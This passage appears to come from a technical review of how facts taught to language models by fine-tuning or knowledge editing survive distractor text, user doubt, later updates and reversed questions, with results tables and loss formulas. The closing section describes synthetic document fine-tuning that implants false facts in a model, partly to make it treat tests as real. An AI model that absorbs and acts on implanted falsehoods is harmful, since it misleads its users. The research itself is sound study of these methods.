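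It is also unclear whether repetition helps with longer texts. In the first version of their paper, from 2025, Wu and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only simple facts, such as who wrote a book. With Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, later practice failed even after 540 passes over the text. More passes over a biography in a fixed order may only make the model rely more on clues other than the name, and a line with a placeholder has no such clues.

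## What distractor text does to recall

The effect of distractor text depends mostly on what it contains. An unrelated passage hardly changes recall, while text that suggests a different answer can cut it by half or more. An early sign of this was that RoBERTa's recall of birthplaces was among the lowest when the query also mentioned that the person died somewhere else.

Most of the later evidence comes from models in which researchers replaced a known fact.

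### Knowledge editing

Knowledge editing changes one or more facts in a trained model by making targeted adjustments to its weights or computation. An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the answer. For example, a model that names Apple as Tim Cook's employer would name Amazon after the edit. Researchers often test with false answers like this one because the model can't have learned them in pretraining.

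Two well-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, treat part of the model as a lookup table. At the last token of the subject's name, a feed-forward layer computes a vector $k$, called the key, and multiplies it by a matrix $W$. The result, $v = Wk$, is called the value and carries information about the subject. MEMIT searches for a value that makes the model produce the new answer, then changes $W$ so that the subject's key leads to that value. With the edited keys and values as the columns of $K_E$ and $V_E$, and the keys of facts that should stay the same in $K_0$, the new matrix is

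$$\widehat W = \arg\min_{W'} \ \|W'K_E - V_E\|_F^2 + \lambda\,\|W'K_0 - WK_0\|_F^2$$

The first term installs the new answers, the second protects the other facts, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Some methods don't change the model's original weights. SERAC keeps the edits in a separate memory and uses a classifier to detect prompts that concern them. IKE puts the new fact into the prompt, along with worked examples. FT-M is closer to the training in the earlier experiments because it fine-tunes the model on the new answer.

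An edited model has learned two answers, the old one from pretraining and the new one from the edit. Results from editing therefore apply best to fine-tuning that updates something a model already knows, such as the name of a company's chief executive. They probably overstate how much distractors harm recall of entirely new facts, such as the capital of Velmora, because the model has no old answer to return to.

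### An unrelated passage

Jang and colleagues have the most direct evidence on newly learned facts. They placed the same unrelated 30-token passage before every prompt and tested both of their Pythia-410M models, the one that had practiced only statements and the one that had practiced five templates:

| Prompt | Statement-only, no passage | Statement-only, with passage | Five-template, no passage | Five-template, with passage |
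|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| "- Capital of X is" | 0.948 | 0.972 | 0.985 | 0.997 |
| "The capital of X:" | 0.024 | 0.011 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.977 | 0.995 |

The distractor passage changed recall by at most 2.4 percentage points, and that change was an improvement. It did not make working prompts fail or failing prompts work. This fits the finding that recall in these models depends mainly on the last few words before the answer, which the passage does not change.

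The training text may also have helped the models on this test. Each capital appeared in the middle of Wikipedia text, so a prompt that starts with unrelated sentences resembles the training data more than a bare prompt does. A model trained only on isolated facts might do worse. A test with one short passage also can't show how several pages of text would affect recall.

Tests on edited models with longer text mostly agree. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-chat a Wikipedia profile of the subject before the request, then added a profile of another, randomly chosen subject in front of that. The second profile lowered accuracy only from 81.2% to 79.9% for facts edited with MEMIT and from 55.7% to 51.7% with ROME, but from 70.9% to 42.2% with SERAC. SERAC relies on a classifier to recognize when a prompt concerns an edit, and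 the extra text probably made this harder.

### Text about the subject or the old answer

Related text harms recall more than unrelated text. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, built a benchmark, CHED, to measure this. They started from 21,782 edits, such as changing Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer. For each edit, they collected everything directly linked in Wikidata to the subject, the old answer or the new answer. Basketball, for instance, is linked to FIBA, the sport's governing body.

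Many of these links are too general to be useful; the word "English" alone turned up 10,664 times. So for each entity, the researchers took the ten rarest linked words and kept the five closest to it in meaning. GPT-4o mini then wrote a sentence around each of the five words. Each sentence could have at most 20 words and had to lead naturally into the request. For example, one of the sentences about FIBA described how it regulates international competitions.

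After edits with MEMIT, distractor sentences built on rare words linked to the old answer lowered the success rate from 90.9% to 72.7%, while sentences built on common words lowered it only to 88.0%. Park and colleagues chose their rule for selecting words partly because it did the most harm in a trial. CHED therefore shows how badly a short, plausible sentence can interfere with recall, and an average sentence from a real conversation would probably interfere less.

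An edit succeeds in their test if the model's next 50 tokens contain the new answer and never mention the old one. These are the success rates for Llama-3-8B after 1,000 edits with each method. The last column is an average over five general benchmarks, on which the unedited model scores 49.9:

| Method | No added text | Word linked to the subject | Word linked to the old answer | Old answer itself | General ability |
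|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 90.9% | 82.2% | 72.7% | 46.4% | 47.1 |
| JEEP | 73.5% | 65.2% | 56.0% | 35.9% | 45.9 |
| PMET | 79.1% | 65.7% | 57.6% | 36.0% | 48.5 |
| EMMET | 94.2% | 92.5% | 90.5% | 78.0% | 7.4 |
| FT-M | 73.7% | 67.1% | 63.7% | 67.0% | 16.6 |
| CoRE | 92.4% | 89.0% | 83.1% | 55.4% | 47.6 |

JEEP, PMET and EMMET are relatives of MEMIT, and Park and colleagues propose CoRE. Every method loses accuracy in every condition. A word linked to the old answer lowers accuracy by 18 percentage points for MEMIT and JEEP, 22 for PMET, 10 for FT-M and 4 for EMMET. A sentence containing the old answer itself lowers MEMIT's accuracy by almost 45 points.

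The scoring accounts for part of that last figure. If the prompt has just mentioned basketball, a model may mention it again while still naming soccer as Jordan's sport, and the test counts this as a failure. The scoring can also overstate recall. When the added sentence contained the new answer, even the unedited Llama passed 40% of the tests, presumably by repeating the answer from the prompt.

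EMMET and FT-M both badly damaged the model, which may be why they look robust to distractors. After the FT-M edits, Llama answered 6.6% of general trivia questions correctly, down from 63.9%. A model that has lost most of its old knowledge has fewer old answers to give in place of the new one. In the same test on Mistral-7B, FT-M did much less damage and distractors hurt more. They lowered FT-M's success rate from 55.3% to between 37% and 44%, depending on the kind of sentence. Even a sentence that contained the new answer lowered it by 13 points, so competition from the old answer can't be the only cause.

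Ma and colleagues found a smaller effect when they edited one fact at a time. Their related text, a Wikipedia profile of about 300 words with the old answer removed, lowered accuracy from 99.9% to 55.7% with ROME, but only from 100% to 90.6% with FT-M. When they also replaced the subject's name in the request with a pronoun, accuracy fell to 21.3% with ROME, 39.6% with MEMIT and 85.7% with FT-M. ROME and MEMIT attach the new answer to the tokens of the subject's name, which would explain why a pronoun weakens them so much. Fine-tuning doesn't restrict the association to one position.

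### How related words interfere

Any sentence placed before a request changes the model's hidden states, so Park and colleagues checked whether the chosen words were responsible. They kept the sentences and replaced each chosen word with a random one, or replaced the whole sentence with a random one. In a version of the test that examined only the next ten tokens, these are the success rates after edits with MEMIT, using words linked to the old answer:

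| Added sentence | As plain text | In the user's turn of a chat |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen word | 86.5% | 73.9% |
| Random word in its place | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Random sentence | 92.4% | 87.4% |

The chosen word accounts for most of the harm in the chat format, but in plain text it accounts for less than a third of the difference between the chosen and random sentences. In a separate test, the chosen word alone lowered success about as much as the full sentence did.

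Park and colleagues suggest that models pay more attention to what a user writes because developers train them to satisfy users. Their comparison can't separate this effect from that of chat formatting, because the plain-text version had none. Moving even a random sentence to the user's turn lowered success by five points, so some of the drop comes from the format.

They also measured which word in the added sentence received the most attention from the last position before the answer. It was one of the chosen words much more often than chance would predict. After edits with CoRE, words linked to the old answer received less attention, and words linked to the new answer received more. Attention is only indirect evidence of influence, but the change is in the direction one would expect if words linked to the old answer bring it back.

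CoRE builds on MEMIT. When MEMIT searches for the new value, it already places various beginnings before the request, but they start with neutral words such as "The" or "Because" and have little to do with the fact. CoRE uses beginnings that contain the subject, the old answer and the new answer. It also penalizes the model for having different hidden states after different beginnings. If $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the beginnings, $p$ is the request and $o^*$ is the new answer, CoRE chooses the value

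$$v^* = \arg\min_{v}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_v(o^*\mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(v) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\big\|h_i^{\ell}-h_j^{\ell}\big\|^2$$

The first term makes the new answer likely after every beginning, and the second protects other knowledge about the subject. In the third, $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state in layer $\ell$ after beginning $i$, $L$ is the number of layers included and $D$ is the length of the vector. The sum over pairs equals $N$ times the summed squared distances of the states from their mean, so this term penalizes their variance:

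$$\sum_{i<j}\|h_i-h_j\|^2 = N\sum_{i}\|h_i-\bar h\|^2$$

The penalty addresses a side effect of editing. An ordinary MEMIT edit moves the values that the model computes after different beginnings further apart, which suggests that the edit has partly fitted those particular beginnings.

When the prompt contained a word linked to the old answer, the more relevant beginnings raised success from 72.7% to 80.1%, and adding the penalty raised it to 83.1%. When the prompt contained the old answer itself, success rose from 46.4% to 49.8% and then to 55.4%. CoRE therefore removes about half of the loss from related words but leaves most of the loss from the old answer itself. General ability was nearly the same with CoRE as with MEMIT.

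### A competing answer in the prompt

A prompt can also state a wrong answer. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They made 47,299 prompts by pairing 218 countries with the capitals of other countries, and used smaller sets for five other relations. Models learn facts like these in pretraining, if at all, so the study doesn't test recall of fine-tuned facts.

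When the prompt contained a false statement, the models on average gave the correct capital in 30% of cases, the correct official language in 58%, and the correct location of a company's headquarters in 7%. Some of these low figures reflect missing knowledge. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, for example, could not name the author of any book in the test even without a false statement in the prompt. Most of the models did know the capitals, so for that relation the false statement conflicted with what they had learned.

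Larger models were more likely to keep to the memorized answer, with a rank correlation of 0.48 between model size and how often the model gave the memorized capital. Post-training had no consistent effect. It made the Qwen3 models less likely to give the real capital, but made the instruction-tuned Ministral models more likely to give it.

The wording of the request mattered more than any of this. After the question-and-answer prompt, Qwen3-14B never preferred the real capital to the false one. It preferred the real capital 71% of the time after "The capital of Poland is" and 95% of the time after "Of course, the capital of Poland is". This is surprising because the request without "Of course" repeats the opening of the false statement word for word, which should make copying easier. A model's resistance to a competing answer therefore depends on how the request is worded, and a test with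 one template can make the same model look completely vulnerable or almost immune.

Unrelated text had little effect on its own, but it can matter when the prompt also contains a false answer. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, this raised the rate of false answers from 29% to 93%. When the same text came before the false statement, the rate was 41%. In other model families, text between the false statement and the question reduced false answers, by up to 28 percentage points in Qwen3 models and up to 39 in Ministral models, perhaps because it separated the two.

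Repetition had a clearer effect. Stating the false capital twice made every Pythia model give it in 85% to 97% of cases. In all 31 models, a fluent passage of about 120 tokens supporting the false claim also produced more false answers than the single sentence did.

Distractor text could override a newly fine-tuned fact more easily. In 17 of the 31 models, the real capital was favored more often for countries that people write about a lot, which suggests that a fact is harder to override when the model has had more exposure to it. A short fine-tuning run provides far less exposure. But frequency made no difference in the largest model, Qwen3-32B, so exposure may matter less in models with more training.

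When the prompt contradicts a learned fact, the model may be right to follow the prompt, since the user may be supplying newer information. A developer has to decide which source should take precedence before treating either result as a failure.

### Doubt and conversation

A user can put pressure on a fact without adding information, simply by doubting it. Ma and colleagues tested this in 2024 with two prompts. One objected that the answer must be something else and asked the model to rethink. The other proposed the old answer and went on to include a ready-made apology from the model. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-chat:

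| Method | New answer, no added text | New answer, after doubt | Old answer, after doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.9% | 16.9% | 40.7% |
| MEMIT | 99.9% | 24.2% | 33.9% |
| SERAC | 100.0% | 9.0% | 40.8% |
| IKE | 99.7% | 1.3% | 49.3% |
| FT-M | 100.0% | 7.1% | 42.7% |

FT-M held up well after a related passage but not after doubt, so resistance to one kind of distractor doesn't imply resistance to another. IKE shows the same contrast, with 93.2% after a related passage and 1.3% after doubt. These figures are hard to interpret because the second prompt includes both an apology and the old answer, so the test mixes doubt with a competing answer. A model that changes its answer after an apology is continuing the text consistently. The larger Llama-2-13B kept the new answer more often, in 44.8% of cases with ROME and 58.7% with MEMIT.

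In one experiment, GPT-4 played a user who chatted with an edited model for up to five turns and tried to confuse it by asking about related facts. In one conversation, the edited model named the biologist Richard Dawkins as the author of the novel *Misery*, then contradicted itself when asked about his profession. In 38% of 50 conversations, the model went back to the old answer. In another 22%, it withdrew the new answer without returning to the old one. All of these edits were false, so they conflicted with the model's other knowledge. A model should be less likely to abandon an edit that corrects an error.

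Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, collected questions that each model answered wrongly, edited the right answers into the model, and then challenged it for up to ten turns with messages such as "Your answer to the original question is wrong." The robustness score is the share of cases in which the model still answered "Yes" when asked to confirm the corrected fact.

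The scores depended heavily on the model. In Llama-2-7B, they fell sharply over the ten turns with every editing method. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, they barely changed over the ten turns after ROME or MEMIT edits. Methods that don't change the weights did poorly, even though they were the best at correcting the answer initially. Edits with LoRA, which does change the weights, were also fragile. A model that tends to agree with any question would score well on this test without knowing the fact.

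Ma and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama-2, the family that was swayed by every method here. Their low figures may therefore reflect that model's tendency to agree with users as much as how firmly it had learned the facts. Both studies are from 2024, and current models may not react in the same way, given that Llama-2 and Llama-3 differed.

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) find in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* that certain prefixes bring back a model's answers from before an edit. This suggests that editing may suppress much of the earlier knowledge without erasing it.

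### When familiar text is missing

Recall can also suffer because the prompt leaves out text that came before the fact in training. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context reliance in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*. They describe their work as editing, but they trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on whole passages with ordinary next-token prediction, using LoRA, a method related to it, or fine-tuning of a single part of the model. Their results are therefore directly relevant to fine-tuning.

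Each passage contained several facts, and the researchers asked about them in the order they appeared. Scores fell steadily from the first fact to the last. ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one in the same order, fell by as much as 56%. The decline appeared with every training method and in both models, whether the request was an unfinished sentence or a question.

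To find out why recall dropped, the researchers inserted the text that had preceded each fact in training before the request, making sure that it didn't contain the answer. For facts late in the passage, the probability of the right answer had fallen far without this text and almost fully recovered with it. So the models had learned the later facts but depended on the earlier sentences to produce them. Some of the recovery could instead come from guessing, because a passage about the subject can help even a model that never learned the fact.

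The pattern resembles the one in the biographies, where a model could infer an employer from earlier details. Zhou and colleagues propose a more general cause that doesn't require the earlier text to identify the answer. They prove that a single training step can teach a simplified transformer to associate an answer with a mixture of the relevant word and whatever else it attended to during that step.

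A small calculation, less general than their proof, illustrates the idea. Suppose the model predicts from the average of the words it attends to. A relevant word $p$ already points to some other answer with strength $s$, and a second word $q$, which merely happens to be there, points to nothing. Training on the two words together raises the new answer's score by $g$, and in this simple case the gain is the same when $p$ later appears alone. With both words present, $p$ makes up half of the average, so the other answer scores only $s/2$. Without $q$, it scores $s$. The new answer therefore wins with the familiar text and loses without it whenever

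$$\frac{s}{2} < g < s$$

Like the theorem, this calculation applies only if the model already associates the relevant word with a rival answer. That answer could be an outdated fact if the person is real, but for an invented person it would have to be a common guess, which stronger training would overcome.

Zhou and colleagues first tried splitting each passage into separate sentences. This slightly improved recall of later facts but clearly hurt recall of the first ones, and the decline remained. They think the split left pronouns such as "he" with nothing to refer to.

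Their own method, COIN, keeps the passage whole and adds a penalty during training. At every position $t$ in a passage of $T$ tokens, it compares the model's prediction from the full preceding text with its prediction from only the last $k$ tokens:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(P(\cdot\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\,\Big\|\,P(\cdot\mid x_{t-k+1},\dots,x_t)\Big)$$

For positions near the start, the short version begins at the first token. The penalty is zero when the earlier text makes no difference, so it pushes the model to predict each fact from nearby words. It works like the losses that penalize different answers to paraphrases, except that the two prompts differ in length instead of wording. Another term limits weight changes that would affect unrelated text.

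COIN reduced the drop in ROUGE-L between the first and last facts from 41.8% to 22.9%. Llama's overall score on unfinished sentences rose from 51.8 to 60.2, but almost all of that gain disappeared when the researchers removed the alignment penalty. On questions, the score rose from 42.8 to 47.0. The unedited model already scored 36.7, so the answers still lacked most of what the passages contained. Some decline may remain partly because $k$ is fixed, and some facts need more of the surrounding text than others.

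### Whether varied templates are enough

Training on varied templates teaches a model to respond to different kinds of request, which helps when the form of the request is the obstacle. In most of these cases, though, the model can already answer the request. The unrelated passage did not reduce recall even in the Pythia model trained only on statements, so there was no loss for varied templates to prevent.

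Varying the text around the request addresses the problem more directly, and it helps when the distractor is related text. CoRE does this by placing more relevant text before the request, and Ma and colleagues similarly changed ROME to use more varied text there during editing. With the ROME change, accuracy after a related passage rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, but accuracy after an expression of doubt fell slightly, from 16.9% to 13.5%. Neither method included user objections in the added text, so neither trained the model to keep its answer when someone disputes it.

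Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAKE* that edits are fragile because they are usually fitted to a single prompt. Their method changes the model's hidden states for many paraphrases and logical consequences of a fact, and they report that it outperforms ROME when context is added. The method also has to detect whether a prompt concerns the edited fact, and a distractor could interfere with that step too.

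Paraphrasing did not remove the model's reliance on context. When Zhou and colleagues trained on several paraphrases of each passage, recall got worse at every position in the passage and still declined towards the end. This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, who reported large gains from training Llama on biographies with five rewordings. Zhou and colleagues suspect that their paraphrases introduced noise. If the paraphrases also kept the facts in their original order, each fact still followed the same information, much as in the reworded biographies whose sentences stayed in a fixed order. Shuffling the sentences would break that pattern, as long as each one names its subject.

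The most effective remedy for doubt that Ma and colleagues tried was to have the system separate the actual request from the rest of the input before answering. This required no training and raised accuracy after doubt from 16.9% to 75.5%. It also lowered accuracy on fill-in-the-blank requests from 67.0% to 41.7%, so a developer would need to apply it selectively.

Varied templates alone are therefore unlikely to protect a fact against a competing answer or a user who doubts it. The capitals experiment could test this. Researchers would place a false statement, such as "The capital of Velmora is Ostrin", before each request and compare the statement-only and five-template models on requests that both can answer. If both models repeated the false answer equally often, variety in the templates would offer no protection. A third model could be trained on prompts that contain false statements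 about other countries, always followed by the right answer. If that model still answered Tessrin, it would show that a model can learn to resist distractors on some facts and do the same on the rest, as it does with new kinds of request. However, the same model may also ignore a user's genuine corrections.

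## Whether varied training gives more than recall

Someone who teaches a model a fact would expect it to do more than repeat that fact. Varied training helps a model apply a fact to a new case, such as using what it learned about the metal Zorvathine to explain how to melt it. But a model can learn a fact in thirty wordings and still be unable to answer the reversed question. For example, a model taught that the capital of Velmora is Tessrin may be unable to say which country Tessrin belongs to.

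### Applying a fact

O'Neill and colleagues tested this with 247 invented facts, most of which contradict general knowledge. They taught each fact to a Qwen3 model in one of two ways. Repeated-statement training used the same sentence in two fixed formats. Varied training used 24 examples, which included rewordings, questions with answers, scenarios that mention a consequence, and contrasts with the common belief that the fact contradicts. They then asked new questions of five types:

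| Type | What the model has to do | Example for Zorvathine |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | State the fact | Describe when the metal melts |
| Paraphrase | State it in reply to a different wording | Say what strong cooling does to the metal |
| Application | Act on it | Explain how to turn a solid piece into liquid |
| Composition | Combine it with other knowledge | Judge whether a vessel made of the metal could hold liquid nitrogen |
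| Counterfactual | Contrast it with the usual rule | Say how the metal differs from others when it cools |

Strict grading accepts only the conclusion that the question asks for. Lenient grading also accepts an answer that only states the relevant fact. If the model answers the question about the vessel by saying only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, it passes lenient grading but fails strict grading, because it hasn't used the fact to answer the question.

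Lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy after training on repeated statements, and 3 to 4 points higher after varied training. The results were similar for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models trained with LoRA and for the 4-billion-parameter model with full fine-tuning. Strict accuracy was also higher after varied training, so the gap did not shrink merely because the models stopped stating the facts.

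Some of the varied examples included consequences of the fact, which could have prepared the model for the test. This is probably not the main reason for the improvement, because 24 prompts that only asked for or restated the fact reduced the gap almost as much.

### Keeping a fact while learning others

Developers usually update a model more than once. O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B twenty facts one after another, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next. After the last update, strict accuracy on the first nineteen facts was 1% when they had taught every fact as a repeated statement and 46% when they had taught every fact with varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

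One might conclude that varied training stores a fact more firmly, but another experiment contradicts this. The researchers taught a model one fact and then ten others, choosing the training for the original fact and for the later facts separately. They did this for 24 original facts, with three runs each. The table gives strict accuracy on the original fact at the end:

| Training for the original fact | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
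|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the original fact by 37.6 points on average. Using them for the original fact lowered that accuracy by 2.4 points, which could be due to chance. Varied training therefore made each update less harmful to facts the model had already learned, but did not protect the newly taught fact from later updates. If a developer teaches a model a fact in many wordings, the model could still forget it if the next update repeats a single sentence.

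One reason may be the larger weight changes that repeated sentences cause, which O'Neill and colleagues did not control for. They did test whether LoRA updates interfere because they act on overlapping directions in the model's hidden states. A penalty that reduced this overlap by more than half had no clear effect. Accuracy on application and composition questions was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it.

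The share of earlier facts the model kept also depended on the training method. In distillation, the model learns to match the predictions of a teacher, here a copy of the model that has the fact in its prompt. With the same varied prompts, the model kept 13% of its earlier facts when the teacher wrote the training answers, and 27% to 31% when the model wrote them itself and the teacher supplied the probabilities for each token. Training directly on varied examples kept more, at 46%.

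Newer facts seem to have displaced older ones in the model's answers, but the older facts may still be in its weights. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact. Learning the fact had raised the log probability of a sentence stating it, and in the median case 69% of that increase remained. Of the model's wrong answers about these facts, 69% contained material from a fact it had learned later.

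This is only indirect evidence. The researchers measured one sentence per fact and did not show that the lost answers could be recovered. Training on twenty similar statements might also raise the probability of any sentence of that kind.

Varied training did not prevent other damage. After the model was trained on twenty facts, its average score on 100 general problems had fallen from 81.0% to 62.3%. Its accuracy at using a new fact given in the prompt had also fallen, from 83.3% to 73.9%. Some of its failures on earlier facts may therefore come from this general decline.

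### Combining facts

Dai and colleagues tested whether a model can combine two facts it has just learned. For example, they taught models that the embryo expresses the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets this gene. They then asked which drug targets the genes that the embryo expresses. The question doesn't name IGFBP3, so the model has to supply it.

Six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters learned 1,000 facts each. They recalled 97% to 100% of the facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the combined questions. When one model was trained on different numbers of facts, from 100 to 10,000, its accuracy on the combined questions stayed between 8% and 18%.

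The models did much better, at 77% to 98%, when asked which gene two drugs have in common. But that gene is also the trained answer for each drug, so a model can often get the question right by recalling one fact.

To test whether the model already contained the missing information, Dai and colleagues copied the hidden state at the name of the starting entity, such as the embryo, from one layer to another while the model processed a combined question. With the best pair of layers for each question, accuracy rose to between 18% and 54%. Most of the useful states came from early or late layers and helped when copied into the middle ones. They conclude that fine-tuning had stored the facts in layers where the computation that combines facts could not use them.

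These figures are an upper limit, because a question counted as solved if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, or 1,296 possible pairs. As a control, the researchers inserted states from unrelated facts. This raised that model's accuracy from 11% to 18%, while the question's own states raised it to 54%. But the control allowed only one attempt per layer, so it had far fewer chances to succeed by luck. A comparison of positions gives better support. In about 500 cases where Qwen2.5-7B had memorized the facts but couldn't combine them, moving the state at the entity's name recovered 64% of the answers, compared with 14% for the state at a random position.

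Dai and colleagues then built this correction into training. Their loss pulls the hidden state in a middle layer towards the state in a deeper one:

$$L = -\log P(y \mid x) + \frac{\lambda}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}\frac{\big\|h_i^{\text{mid}}-h_i^{\text{late}}\big\|^2}{\big\|h_i^{\text{late}}\big\|^2}$$

Here $x$ is a question about a single fact, $y$ is its answer, and $T$ contains the tokens of the entity's name. The middle layer is halfway through the model and the late layer is three quarters of the way through. Training treats the late state as fixed, so the second term changes only the layers up to the middle one. These are the accuracies on combined questions, with no intervention at test time:

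| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the added term ($\lambda = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.2% | 15.7% |

The models still recalled at least 97% of the individual facts. Every run showed the improvement, but the models got more than four fifths of the combined questions wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, asking an ordinarily fine-tuned model to write out the two steps worked better, with 28.8% answered correctly.

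Each fact in this experiment appeared in only one wording, so the results don't show whether variety would have helped. Allen-Zhu and Li test this more directly in a second study of their fictional biographies. They started with a model that had learned five reworded and shuffled biographies per person and could recall almost everyone's birth date and 98% of their majors. They then ranked the 100 majors arbitrarily and fine-tuned the model on questions about which of two people had the higher-ranked major.

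Varied training made people's majors easy to recall, but the model could barely compare two majors without stating them first. After training on questions about 50,000 people, it got 53.9% of the comparisons right for other people, when guessing would give 50.5%. Accuracy was 99.6% when the model learned to write down both majors before answering, but this training hardly helped when it had to answer directly, where accuracy was 55.0%.

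The model could also fail to give a person's birth year even when it could give the full date. The biographies always gave the year after the month and day, and the model seems to have needed those words first to generate the year.

O'Neill and colleagues found better results on composition, probably because their questions were easier in two ways. The question about the vessel combines one new fact with one the model learned in pretraining, that liquid nitrogen is very cold. The model could also write a full reply, which let it state the fact before drawing a conclusion.

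The kind of variety also matters. Zhang, Li and Wu found that their models combined facts far better after training on text that required connecting separate statements than after training on ten direct wordings of each fact.

Writing out the steps helps only if the model recalls the right fact. Zhao and colleagues tested this with reasoning problems that don't mention the fact's subject. For instance, they taught Gemini that a High Commissioner named Brenton Browder met 107 Australian parliamentarians, then asked how many parliamentarians such an official could realistically expect to meet in one term, without naming Browder.

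Accuracy on these problems was relatively low after training in any format, including worked reasoning problems, which prepared the models best. The problems were solvable, since the researchers kept only those that a model answered correctly in five out of five attempts with the facts in its prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the problems are hard partly because the model must identify the subject from a description, while training taught it to go from the subject to the description.

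### Reversing a fact

A model that has learned "The capital of Velmora is Tessrin" may be unable to say which country has Tessrin as its capital. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines it for a fact of the form $A\,R\,B$, where the reversed question gives $B$ and asks for $A$ under the inverse relation $R^{-1}$. Reversing a fact therefore means inverting the relation as well as swapping the names. For example, "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise."

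Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote each of 30 facts in 30 wordings but always put the name first. For another 30 facts, they always put the description first. The largest model gave these results on new prompts:

| Order in training | Prompts in the same order | Prompts in the reverse order |
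|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the prompt gave the description of someone whose name had always come first in training, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. The model can make the inference, since it easily reverses a fact stated in the prompt.

The training loss explains why rewording doesn't help. Let $n$ be the name and $d$ the description. Every wording with the name first adds a term of the form $-\log P(d \mid n, \ldots)$, where the dots stand for the other words. None adds $-\log P(n \mid d, \ldots)$, so the model never learns to produce the name after the description. A prompt such as "Velmora's capital is" also changes the word order, but the model still has to produce Tessrin after Velmora, whereas the answer to the reversed question is Velmora.

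Practice on other facts doesn't teach models to reverse a fact either, although it taught Pythia to answer after a list entry. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on some facts in both orders, and it still couldn't reverse the rest. Allen-Zhu and Li gave a model much more practice, training it on everyone's biographies and on reversed questions about 50,000 of the people. It still identified almost none of the other people from their details, even when the biographies were reworded and shuffled and repeated the full name at the start of each sentence. Accuracy improved only when the biographies gave some of the details before the name.

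GPT-3 is an old model, but the newer ones in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* also did worse on reversed questions.

The remedy is to train on the other direction too. For a list of capitals, a developer can add templates that end with the country, such as "Tessrin is the capital of Velmora". *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) did this automatically by training models on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation.

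Varied training may teach a model two separate facts rather than one that works in both directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared methods that hide words and train a model to restore them. The models could answer reversed questions only if training had made them predict the original subject. Probes and distances between hidden states suggested that the models stored the two directions as separate entries.

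*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that ordinary left-to-right models can also overcome the reversal curse if the training data includes certain regularizing examples. It shows that even a one-layer transformer can then learn to reverse facts.

### Facts taught through thousands of documents

In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers have one language model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat a chosen fact as true, then train another model on them. They often use this method to implant false facts, for example to see how a model behaves when it takes a test situation to be real.

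Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. To test whether the model would use this fact, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. Another language model judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one.

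The trained models used most of the implanted facts in such tasks, but less reliably when a fact, such as a false law of gravity, contradicted basic knowledge. AlphaEdit, a method related to MEMIT, did poorly even though the researchers gave it every part of each fact as a separate edit.

Slocum and colleagues also tested the effect of variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different prompts they used to generate them. In the least varied set, all the documents were paraphrases of one description, which was enough for recall with this much training text. More variety hardly changed the answers to direct questions, but greatly improved the model's use of the fact in other tasks.

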